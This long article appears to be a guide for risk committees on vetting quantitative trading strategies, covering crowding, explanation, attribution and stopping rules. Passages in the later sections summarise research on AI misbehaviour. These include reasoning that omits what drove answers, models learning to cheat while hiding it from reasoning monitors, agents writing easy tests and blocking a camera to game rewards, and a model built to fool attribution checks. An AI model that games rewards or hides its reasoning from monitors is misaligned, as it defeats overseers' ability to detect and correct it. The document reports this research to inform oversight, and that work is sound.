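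How much a fund lost depended heavily on when it sold. The table applies the contrarian strategy's returns to a fund that started the week with $100 million and leverage of 8:1, ignoring the cost of selling:

| What the fund did | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Stayed at 8:1 all week | $94.5 million |
| Cut leverage to 4:1 on Wednesday evening | $91.0 million |
| Sold everything on Wednesday evening | $86.3 million |
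| Cut leverage to 4:1 on Thursday evening | $85.4 million |
| Sold everything on Thursday evening | $76.4 million |

Even a fund that stayed at 8:1 leverage had to close some positions after each loss. A fund that kept its positions at $800 million throughout would have lost only 1.7%, but its leverage would have reached almost 11:1 by Thursday evening, which its lenders might not have allowed. At 2:1, the strategy lost only 0.4% over the week.

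Holding on was the better choice that week, but nobody could have been sure of that on Thursday evening. A second day like Thursday would have cost a fund with 8:1 leverage another 11%. The safer lesson is to borrow little enough that a temporary loss doesn't force a sale. But funds have a reason to borrow more, because a fund that borrows more than its rivals will report higher returns until the next forced sale.

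### Ways to measure crowding

Nobody publishes a complete list of who holds what, so the committee has to rely on indirect measures.

The easiest check is return correlation. The firm can simulate the contrarian strategy and the five factor portfolios every day, then see whether its own strategy tends to lose when they do. Suppose a regression finds that the firm's strategy usually loses 0.5% when the contrarian strategy loses 1%. The firm's strategy would then lose about 3.4% in a repeat of August 7 to 9. The real loss could be much larger, because correlations measured in calm periods can rise sharply when many funds sell together.

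Overlap in holdings is more direct. If $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the shares of two portfolios invested in stock $i$, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(w_i, v_i)$$

If one fund has 3% of its money in a stock and the other has 2%, that stock adds 2 percentage points to their overlap. The firm can calculate this for its own strategies, but it has only limited data on its rivals. US rules have long required large managers to publish their holdings of US stocks each quarter, but managers can leave out their bets against stocks and publish up to 45 days after the quarter ends. A strategy that trades every week will have changed its portfolio several times by then.

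Short interest is the share of a company's stock that investors have borrowed and sold to bet against it. When short interest is high, many investors may have to buy the stock back at once, which would push its price up. But the figure doesn't show who made these bets or whether they would have to close them at the same time.

The committee should also ask how long the firm would need to sell its positions. If it holds $20 million of a stock that trades $50 million a day, and it limits itself to 10% of the trading, it needs four days. If ten other funds each hold the same amount and all eleven must share that 10%, they need 44 days. This measure looks best in calm markets, when trading is easy, but Khandani and Lo's estimates for July 2007 show how quickly trading conditions can change.

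Daily returns can indicate that a position is hard to trade. The price of such a position adjusts slowly, so one day's return tends to resemble the next. Khandani and Lo examined a bet on natural gas prices that the hedge fund Amaranth Advisors had allegedly made. The correlation between one day's price change and the next became statistically significant in April 2006, about five months before the fund collapsed. But they chose this example after the collapse, so it doesn't show how often the measure gives false alarms.

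All these measures can stay high for years without a large loss, so they are better for deciding how much to invest than for predicting when to sell. The hypothetical firm can also examine the 99 candidates it rejected. If 30 of them make almost the same trades as the winner, other firms searching the same data have probably found the strategy too.

### Losses from 2024 to 2026

Chinese quantitative funds suffered heavy losses in February 2024. Many of them held shares in small companies, some with borrowed money, and had to sell when those shares fell sharply. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended trading by one firm, Ningbo Lingjun, for three days after it sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within about a minute of the market opening on February 19.

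The losses in the summer of 2025 were slower. Goldman Sachs estimated that systematic stock funds, which trade by rules, lost about 4% from early June to late July. Heavily shorted stocks rose during that period, which hurt funds that had bet against them. A committee watching only for large daily losses could have missed these losses.

In 2026, different kinds of funds began to have sizable losses on the same day more often. Goldman lends to hedge funds, so it can track the performance of many of them. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives Goldman's figures for stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026, they did so on February 4, July 28 and October 15.

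They did so again on October 22, when stock pickers lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%. According to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*, this was the first time since the pandemic that all three had lost more than 1% in a day.

Crowding is a likely cause, but the case is less clear than in 2007. The contrarian strategy lost money on two days when the S&P 500 rose, whereas on October 22 the Nasdaq 100, which is mostly technology stocks, fell 2.9%. Some funds may just have owned many technology stocks. Funds that borrow more will also cross a fixed threshold such as 0.8% more often, even if their positions are no more alike than before.

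Two other findings support the crowding explanation. Hedge funds were net sellers of a group of about 100 AI-related stocks on every trading day from October 8 to 14. An index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48% in October, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that funds then cut their leverage at the fastest pace since March. This fits the fourth step of the unwind hypothesis, although it doesn't show that the cuts caused further losses.

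### AI systems that make the same trades

The funds in 2007 had similar positions partly because people had studied the same data. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises on financial regulation, warned in 2024 that trading could become more correlated if firms use the same AI models and data. The Bank of England gave a similar warning in 2025, but neither institution reported that this had already happened.

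There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A firm that switches to another leading model may therefore get less independence than it expects.

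The trading evidence is weaker. In the first of Barton and colleagues' two fleets, every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, to trade 12 cryptocurrency tokens. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. That count is less striking given that the agents made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes.

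The agents' portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between two agents, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of the increase may have come from the contest's rules, which regularly eliminated the weakest token. Two agents that each pick six of 12 tokens at random will share about three, for an overlap of a third. If only nine tokens are left and each agent still picks six, they will share about four, for an overlap of a half. Without a comparison group using different models, the study can't show how much of the similarity came from the shared model.

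The second fleet gives clearer evidence that agents can make similar trades because they see the same information. Its software showed each agent nine of about 100 available assets, including the three with the largest recent gains. Those nine assets accounted for 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random. Agents chose the third-largest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on that list. Firms with different models could therefore still crowd into the same trades if they all buy data from one supplier that highlights the same stocks.

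In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models in a classic experiment in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. The models copied others less than people had and relied more on their own information. But agents that share a model and read the same news can still make the same trade without copying each other, because their private judgements may already be the same.

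A firm that uses a language model to trade can test for shared positions before investing. It can give the same market data to several widely used models, run each one several times, and count how often they choose the same trades as its own system. If they usually do, the committee should assume that other firms will hold the same positions and try to sell them at the same time.

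## Deciding how much explanation to demand

A strategy can pass all the earlier checks without anyone knowing why it makes money. The risk committee can accept it on its results, refuse it until somebody explains why it works, or settle for a partial explanation. The choice matters most when the results are inconclusive, as they are for the hypothetical firm's strategy, whose deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.70.

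### The case for a reason

Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2019), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, want researchers to state an economic rationale before they test anything. They illustrate the danger of testing without one using a rule that picks stocks by a letter in their ticker symbols. The rule backtests well because anyone who tries enough letters will find one that worked.

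A firm that asks for a rationale before testing each strategy will test fewer of them. If only ten of the firm's 100 candidates had a rationale and it had tested only those, with the same winner and the same spread of results, the deflated Sharpe ratio would have been 0.94 instead of 0.70, just short of the usual requirement.

In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), López de Prado argues that researchers should go beyond a plausible story and state what causes what, because otherwise they can't know which variables to control for. Controlling for the wrong one can give an estimate with the wrong sign, even with unlimited data and no overfitting.

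Knowing why a pattern holds also shows when it should fail. Suppose a strategy buys airline stocks when hotel bookings rise, and this works because cheap fuel increases both travel and airline profits. If a large sporting event raises bookings while fuel stays expensive, the strategy will still buy airlines, even though the reason it worked is gone. Someone who knew the cause would watch fuel prices instead.

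### The case against

Renaissance Technologies, the firm behind the Medallion fund, is the usual example of a firm that trades on signals it can't fully explain. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that by 1997, more than half of the signals its researchers were finding were ones they could not fully understand. They traded some of these anyway, often with less money at first while they looked for an explanation. Rivals were less likely to find patterns with no obvious logic, which was an advantage.

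One very successful firm is weak evidence, because funds that traded unexplained signals and closed get little attention. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann made a broader comparison. They generated about 29,000 ratios from items in company accounts, with no theory about which should matter, and kept those that predicted returns with a t-statistic above 2. They then matched published predictors with data-mined ones that had similar returns and t-statistics over the same years, and tracked how both performed afterwards.

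Published predictors and data-mined ones both kept about 50% of their original returns. Published predictors that their papers explained by risk or an economic model did no better than the data-mined ones. Only those whose papers took no position on the explanation showed signs of doing better.

This is good evidence that a published explanation adds little once the statistical results are known. It is weaker evidence against the protocol of Arnott and colleagues, because many published explanations may have come after the results. The data mining also relied on some theory, since company accounts are a sensible place to look for information about stocks, and most people would expect less from 29,000 rules based on ticker symbols.

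### Why a later reason adds nothing

A convincing reason is evidence for a strategy only if good strategies are more likely to have one than worthless strategies. Suppose a committee thinks one proposal in ten is good. If researchers must write down their reasons before testing, perhaps 60% of good strategies and 20% of worthless ones will have a convincing reason. Having one then triples the odds that a strategy is good, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If researchers may look for a reason after seeing the result, they might find one for 95% of both groups, and the probability would stay at 10%.

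Language models have made it very easy to justify a signal after finding it. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) searched more than 30,000 accounting signals and found 96 that passed demanding tests. They then had language models write three complete academic papers per signal, each with a different theoretical justification. The models sometimes supported these justifications with citations to papers that don't exist.

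An explanation given after a strategy has proved profitable can still be useful if it predicts something nobody has checked. Suppose the firm's researchers say the strategy profits from pension funds that have to sell stocks at the end of each quarter. Its profits should then be largest in those weeks and in stocks that pension funds own. If the researchers haven't looked at either, the committee can test both, preferably in another country's data. If the profits are spread evenly over the year, the committee should reject the explanation, though not necessarily the strategy.

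### Thousands of features and twelve months of data

Researchers have argued for several years about a model that seemed to forecast the US stock market very well for reasons nobody could interpret. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that a model can do better with more parameters than observations. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), a set of slides on this research, advises "Use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features, whereas the usual advice is to keep the number of parameters small.

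Their model starts with 15 predictors, such as interest rates, dividend yields and the previous month's market return, and turns them into as many as 12,000 features. Each feature is the sine of a random combination of the predictors. Each month, the model fits these features to only the previous 12 months of returns and forecasts the next month's return.

With so many features, countless sets of coefficients fit the 12 returns perfectly. The method uses the set with the smallest coefficients, which limits how much the forecasts vary. Adding features creates more sets that fit, so the smallest coefficients can be smaller still. On data from 1926 to 2020, the most complex version had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and its alpha relative to the market had a t-statistic of 2.9.

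Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model was doing. Whenever a regression like this has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns it was trained on. Here that means the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend mainly on how similar today's predictors, $x_t$, are to those $k$ months ago:

$$\text{similarity} = \exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

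The similarity is 0.82 when the squared distance between the two sets of predictors is 0.1, and falls to 0.14 when it is 1. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so recent months are nearly always the most similar and get the most weight. The model therefore buys when the market has recently risen, which is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, every past month is less similar, so the model takes smaller positions.

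Nagel built a simple rule that does the same thing openly:

$$\text{position} = \frac{0.05}{\text{predictor variance}} \times \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{12-k}{78}\, r_{t-k}$$

The latest monthly return, $r_t$, gets 12/78 of the weight, or about 15%, and the oldest gets 1/78. The table compares the rule with the complex model by their information ratios, which are like Sharpe ratios but count only the part of the return that market exposure doesn't explain.

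| Data | Complex model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Artificial returns that tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors with randomly flipped changes | 0.228 | 0.388 |

In the second test, Nagel altered the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have stopped following momentum, but this one continued and lost money. In the third test, Nagel randomly reversed the direction of each predictor's changes. This destroyed much of the information in the predictors but kept their volatility and slow movement. The model did almost as well as before.

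Adding the simple rule to the regression as a factor removed about two thirds of the complex model's alpha and lowered its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. Nagel designed the rule after examining the complex model's behaviour on the same data, so the rule's higher ratio doesn't prove it is the better strategy. But the complex model's record no longer looks like evidence that it had learned something from 12 months of data. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the end of the 1970s.

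### Where the dispute stands

Other critics have questioned how Malamud and colleagues built and tested the model. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, proves that rescaling the features within each 12-month window changes the method, so its theory no longer describes what the model does. Daniel Buncic found that the steady improvement with complexity depended on leaving out a constant term and averaging results over random draws in an unusual way.

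In *Virtue or Mirage?*, Kilic (2026) avoided these problems and tested the approach on eight exchange rates. Averaged across currencies, the forecasts were worse than assuming no change, however strongly Kilic restrained the coefficients. Some forecasts beat that benchmark, most consistently for the Australian dollar, Swiss franc and Japanese yen. One group of trading strategies had a Sharpe ratio of almost 0.40, but its returns became insignificant when Kilic added a constant term, because the model had mostly been picking up each currency's average drift.

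In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud write that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They also ran a test with artificial predictors, on which the model lost its advantage. But Nagel points out that those predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the changes in volatility that the momentum rule needs to adjust its positions. Because the test removed both these changes and the real predictors, it can't show which removal eliminated the advantage.

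Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that a model's poor forecasts can hide a real pattern. They measure predictability by $R^2$, the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. From the predictors alone, they calculate a number, $L$, that reflects how much noise the model will absorb during training. The true predictability is then at least

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{test}} + L}{1 + L}$$

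For example, if a model has an $R^2$ of −0.10 on new data and $L$ is 0.4, the true $R^2$ is at least 21%. Chen and colleagues estimate that it is 20% or more for the US market, although their own model's $R^2$ was negative and the best models reach 1% to 2% a month. The formula assumes that the noise in returns is equally large at all times, which isn't true of markets. Even if the estimate is right, nobody can earn money from a pattern that no model has learned.

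*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) takes a middle position. However strong the pattern is, the method can't beat a forecast of zero unless it restrains its coefficients by some minimum amount. The pattern has to be stronger if the relationship between predictors and returns changes over time. But when Laguerre restrained the coefficients enough, the method produced portfolios that did better than a simple strategy of betting on reversals.

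The general case for complex models is therefore still open, and Nagel agrees that they may do better with decades of data on many stocks. But the most surprising claim, that a model learned to time the market from 12 months of data, has a simpler explanation. Kelly is also an employee of AQR, and Malamud is a consultant there.

### Feature attribution and simple copies

Nagel explained most of the model's behaviour without interpreting any of its 12,000 features. An overseer can often do something similar with an opaque strategy by finding out which inputs it uses and fitting a simple rule to its decisions.

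Feature attribution divides a decision among its inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a strategy buys $100 of a stock when it sees both the price trend and the trading volume, $40 with only the trend, $10 with only the volume, and nothing with neither. The trend contributes $40 if it is added first and $90 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, $65. Volume gets the other $35.

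These numbers depend on what the analyst substitutes for a missing input. Replacing the trend with its average, for instance, can create combinations of trend and volume that never occur in real markets. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that based its decisions on race in real cases but ignored race in the artificial cases that two popular attribution methods used. The methods then often failed to show that race mattered.

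A second approach is to fit a simple model to the strategy's decisions rather than to market returns. If a rule with three inputs reproduces most of the strategy's trades on data not used to fit it, the committee has a readable approximation and can calculate how much the unreadable part adds to returns. If the strategy beat cash by 15 points a year and the simple rule would have beaten cash by 12, the firm could trade the simple rule and give up 3 points a year in exchange for an explanation.

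A rule that matches the strategy on average can still differ from it in important ways. It might take the same positions on 1,200 of the firm's 1,260 trading days, while the strategy made its largest bets on the other 60. The committee should therefore also compare the two on the strategy's worst days and in simulated crashes.

### Removing an input

Attribution can show that a strategy uses an input, but not whether the input helps. A removal test reruns the strategy without the input and compares the results. Wang ran this test in rta-bench-1 by withholding news from the AI agents, which had shown no measurable skill at picking stocks.

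All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock when its headlines were positive. But the news scores had almost no relation to how the stocks did over the next five trading days, with a rank correlation of 0.004.

Wang then had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade the three market periods again, with three random seeds each, which gave 18 pairs of runs. Without headlines, the agents' returns were 0.3 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 higher. When Wang gave each stock another company's headlines, returns were 2.2 points lower, with an interval from 5.3 lower to 1.1 higher. The news might have added a few points to returns, but the agents earned about as much without it.

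Removing the headlines also changes the prompt in other ways, so it is useful to test swapped headlines too. The agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines, but giving them headlines about the wrong company made no measurable difference, so they weren't avoiding losses by reading about the stocks they held. The larger loss could also be luck, since each comparison included seven measures of risk.

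Removal tests can miss an input's importance when another input can substitute for it. If a strategy uses both a stock's price and its return, deleting either may change nothing, because the strategy can derive one from the other. The committee should remove related inputs together. The firm should also retrain the strategy without those inputs, since a strategy trained with them may perform badly when they are suddenly missing, even if it could have done well without them.

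### What a model writes about its decisions

Unlike a conventional trading model, a language model can give written reasons for its trades. Researchers call these reasons faithful if they describe what actually led to the trades.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These are old models now, but the result shows that sensible reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

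Reading a model's reasoning can still help catch misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

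Reasoning that reveals a problem is much stronger evidence than reasoning that doesn't. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is using leaked prices, and that if it is, its reasoning would mention them 25% of the time. If the reasoning mentions leaked prices, the committee has something specific to check. If it doesn't, the chance of a leak falls only from 20% to about 16%.

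Wang's agents gave news as a reason for 29% of their decisions. They sold stocks they held 31.4% of the time when there was bad news, compared with 20.3% for other stocks. Falling prices were apparently enough to prompt these sales, because the agents still sold the stocks with bad news 31.2% of the time when Wang hid the headlines. An overseer who read only the agents' explanations could have overestimated how much the headlines affected their decisions.

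This comparison can't show whether a particular explanation was false, but the committee can test individual reasons by rerunning a decision several times with the stated reason removed. If a model's stated reason for selling is a lawsuit, and it sells just as often when the lawsuit is missing from the prompt, the lawsuit probably wasn't necessary for the decision.

### How much data training by results needs

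An overseer who also trains a system can reward good results, good steps, or both. The system seems to learn more easily from rewards for steps, because a single final score doesn't show which steps were good. But people have to judge the steps, which is expensive.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that outcome supervision, which scores only the final result, doesn't always need much more data than scoring each step. If the final score is the sum of the steps' scores, a program can often work out each step's score from enough totals. For example, if steps A and B together earn 5 points, A and C earn 3, and B and C earn 4, then A is worth 2 points, B 3 and C 1.

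In their theorem, the error in estimating how well a new strategy would do is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $C$ measures how poorly those attempts cover the situations and actions the new strategy would meet. If the new strategy often does things that were rare in the training data, $C$ is large. The theorem says that the extra data needed grows as a power of $H$, which can still be a lot. If $C$ stays the same, going from 10 steps to 100 could require 1,000 times as many attempts to guarantee the same error.

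*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for long chains in which every step must be right. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, 99 will be right on average, but the chance that all are right is only 37%. Adding up scores for the steps would make such a system look nearly perfect.

In Emadi's model, later steps also blur the effect of earlier ones. If each step preserves a fraction $\eta$ of the information about what came before, the final result can identify good and bad steps only within about

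$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end, where $\Delta^2$ measures how much a good step differs from a bad one. Emadi gives the example of a computer-chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers, $\eta$ of 0.85 and $\Delta^2$ of 0.2. The limit is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. Ten times as many wafers would extend the limit by only 14 stages. If $\eta$ were 0.90, the limit would be 72 and a final test would be enough.

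The two results are consistent. Jia and colleagues assume that the final score is a sum and that the recorded attempts cover the relevant situations well. Emadi notes that coverage gets exponentially worse as the chains described in *The Critical Horizon* get longer, so the earlier guarantee no longer helps.

A year of separate trades is closer to the first case, because its profit is the sum of the profits on each trade. Building a strategy is closer to the second, because a data leak in the first step can ruin every later step. An overseer should therefore check the data before letting an AI system take 50 steps to develop a strategy from them. Both results assume that the final score is worth learning from. If the score comes from a backtest that has a leak or doesn't include a market crash, the system will only learn to exploit that flaw more reliably as it gets more data.

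### Approving steps in advance

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) changes what a system can learn from its results. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn a series of harmless-looking steps that together exploit a flaw in the reward, even if nobody understands the plan.

Under MONA, the system learns from each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

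$$\text{score} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval can reward long-term plans, but only ones the overseer considers useful. Later outcomes don't change the action's score, so an opaque plan gets no extra reward.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that its programs would pass, but with MONA it didn't. In another experiment, an agent monitored by a camera was supposed to push only one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes.

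The drawback is that a system trained with MONA won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognize. Suppose a trading system can choose between two actions. The first loses 1 point now and gains 5 later for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, so the overseer doesn't approve it. The second earns nothing now, but the overseer correctly expects it to gain 2 points later. Ordinary training would favour the first action, which totals 4 points, while MONA would favour the second, which totals 2. If the 5-point gain is real, the firm earns 2 points less under MONA, but if the gain comes from a faulty backtest, MONA has prevented the system from learning to exploit the fault.

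MONA doesn't remove the need to check the immediate reward, because a single action can exploit a flaw too. MONA also depends on what the overseer will approve. An overseer who demanded a causal explanation would have rejected many of Renaissance's signals. One who accepted strong statistical evidence could have approved them, but would have needed all the earlier checks to decide which to trust.

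## Setting limits and deciding when to stop

After these checks, the risk committee still knows only that the strategy might be good, and a year of live results would barely change the odds. If the committee uses the strategy anyway, it has to decide how much the firm can lose while finding out whether it works, and what would make the firm stop.

### Starting with an amount the firm can lose

Staged allocation means trading a strategy with a small amount of money and adding more as the evidence improves. The first amount should depend on the worst plausible loss. If the firm is willing to lose $3 million, and simulations show that the strategy would lose 60% in a crash, the firm can start with $5 million.

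Deciding when to add money is harder. If the committee checks the t-statistic every month and adds money once it passes 2, each check gives a worthless strategy another chance to pass by luck. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, avoid this problem with a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and each day bets part of the money that the strategy will do well, fixing the bet before seeing the result. If the strategy is worthless, the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the committee checks.

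The likelihood ratio used earlier to judge one live year, $e^{T(x-1/2)}$, grows and shrinks like this gambler's money. If the committee starts with the same 20% belief that the true Sharpe ratio is 1 rather than 0, it could add money at these levels:

| Likelihood ratio reached | Average wait if the true ratio is 1 | Chance that a worthless strategy ever gets there | Committee's belief at that point |
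|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 years | 33% | 43% |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 10% | 71% |
| 20 | 6.0 years | 5% | 83% |

A strategy earns nothing while it waits for approval. Qu and colleagues applied their test to signals for picking Chinese stocks, and approving a signal with a real edge took about 500 trading days. The portfolio of approved signals had a lower Sharpe ratio after costs than one built without the test, partly because the untested portfolio was already invested during the wait. The test also tended to approve short-term reversal signals first, because they had the strongest daily statistics, but those signals didn't cover their trading costs.

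### Which failure each control limits

Staged allocation is one of several controls that work without an explanation of the strategy's trades:

| Control | Failure it limits |
|---|---|
| Staged allocation | Investing heavily because of an overfitted or leaky backtest |
| Position limit | One company's collapse, or holding more than the firm can sell quickly |
| Leverage limit | A forced sale after a temporary loss |
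| Loss limit | A strategy that has stopped working and keeps losing money |
| Independent review | Errors that the developers missed or had a reason to ignore |
| Change control | Untested or unauthorised changes after approval |
| Emergency stop | A software fault that trades faster than people can react |

The firm should enforce the trading limits with separate software that can block the strategy's orders. Otherwise, a fault in the strategy could also disable the limits.

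A loss limit can't guarantee a maximum loss, because the firm can act on it only after losing money. If a strategy holds stocks worth twice its capital and prices fall 20% overnight, it loses 40% of its capital, even if the firm had planned to stop at 10%. Limits on positions and leverage reduce how much the strategy can lose before the firm can act.

### Stopping after a losing year

The simplest stopping rule is to close a strategy after any year in which it trails cash. Each year, this rule closes half of the worthless strategies still running, but also about 16% of those with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.

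Suppose a firm starts with 100 strategies, of which 20 are good, and applies the rule every year. On average, it will have left:

| Years | Good strategies | Worthless strategies | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 16.8 | 40 | 30% |
| 2 | 14.2 | 20 | 41% |
| 3 | 11.9 | 10 | 54% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 77% |

After five years, most of the remaining strategies are good, but the firm has closed more than half of the good ones it started with. If it instead waited three years and closed the strategies that trailed cash over that whole period, it would close only 4% of the good ones and half of the worthless ones, but all the worthless ones would have traded for three years.

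Whether it is worth waiting longer before closing a strategy depends on how much the bad ones can lose. A strategy with no edge matches cash on average before costs, so running it for another year mainly costs the firm trading fees. Closing a good strategy with $5 million and 10% volatility gives up about $500,000 a year. But if the bad strategies risk a crash or lose money steadily, each extra year costs much more.

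### Watching for losses every day

Most firms don't wait until the end of the year. They watch the drawdown, which is how far a strategy has fallen from its highest value so far. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated how deep drawdowns get when nothing is wrong. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the figures are:

| Time live | Typical deepest drawdown | Exceeded one time in ten |
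|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.7 points | 13.2 points |
| 2 years | 10.1 points | 16.8 points |
| 3 years | 11.6 points | 18.9 points |
| 5 years | 13.7 points | 21.6 points |

A firm that closed every such strategy after a 10-point drawdown would therefore lose about half of its good ones within two years, but it would also remove nearly nine in ten worthless ones. These figures assume normal returns. Landolfi found that skewed returns and clustered volatility affect the depth and length of drawdowns differently, so a firm should simulate returns like its own.

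In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated that after ten years a strategy has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown deeper than about 1.5 times its annual volatility divided by its Sharpe ratio. At a volatility of 10%, this threshold is 10% if the true Sharpe ratio is 1.5, as in the hypothetical firm's backtest, but 30% if it is 0.5. A committee that trusts the backtest will set its limit too tight and stop the strategy for losses that should be expected at a lower Sharpe ratio.

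The 5% figure applies to a single look at the end of ten years. A committee that looks every day sees the deepest drawdown, which is larger. With a true ratio of 1, the formula gives a limit of 15 points, but by Landolfi's figures, the strategy would cross that limit at some point in roughly 40% of five-year periods.

Drawdowns can also last much longer than investors expect. According to *Two centuries of trend following* (2014), a typical drawdown lasts $1/S^2$ years, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio. At a ratio of 0.7, that is two years, and a four-year drawdown would not be exceptional. Rej and colleagues found that a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of ending a decade in a drawdown that has already lasted seven years or more.

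### How CUSUM trades speed against false alarms

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a monitoring method from factory quality control. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) applies it to fund managers. The method keeps a running total of how far returns have fallen short of a target:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + k - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the day's return above cash, and $k$ is halfway between the average returns of a good strategy and a bad one. With a volatility of 10%, a strategy with a ratio of 1 earns 10 points a year above cash and a worthless one earns none, so $k$ is 5 points a year, or about 0.02 a day. A day's loss of 0.50 points adds 0.52 to the total, and a gain of 0.50 subtracts 0.48. The total can't fall below zero, so years of good results don't delay the alarm after a strategy stops working.

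The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The formulas in Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007), in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model*, give this trade-off for normal returns:

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0 | Average delay if it falls from 0.5 to 0 |
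|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 months | 16 months |
| 5 years | 20 months | 32 months |
| 10 years | 29 months | 52 months |
| 20 years | 40 months | 80 months |

The delays are for the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the strategy stops working. The firm in the example would set the threshold at about 21 points to limit false alarms to one every ten years.

Simpler rules do almost as well as CUSUM. A drawdown limit uses the same formula with $k$ set to zero. With a limit of 16 points, a good strategy also has one false alarm every ten years, and a worthless one reaches the limit after about 30 months, only a month later than with CUSUM. The losing-year rule gives a false alarm about every 6.3 years and takes 24 months to remove a worthless strategy, while CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes 23. A firm therefore gains little by refining a rule that uses only the strategy's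 returns, and it needs other information to decide faster.

### What a loss can mean

A large loss can mean that the strategy has stopped working, that it has had bad luck, or that other funds are selling the same positions and prices will soon recover. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio.

Morgan Stanley Investment Management tested CUSUM alarms on stock funds from 1993 to 2020, choosing managers who had recently beaten the median. An alarm counted as correct if the manager's performance didn't improve over the next three years. Only 52.8% were correct, so closing every fund that triggered an alarm would have been little better than deciding by coin toss.

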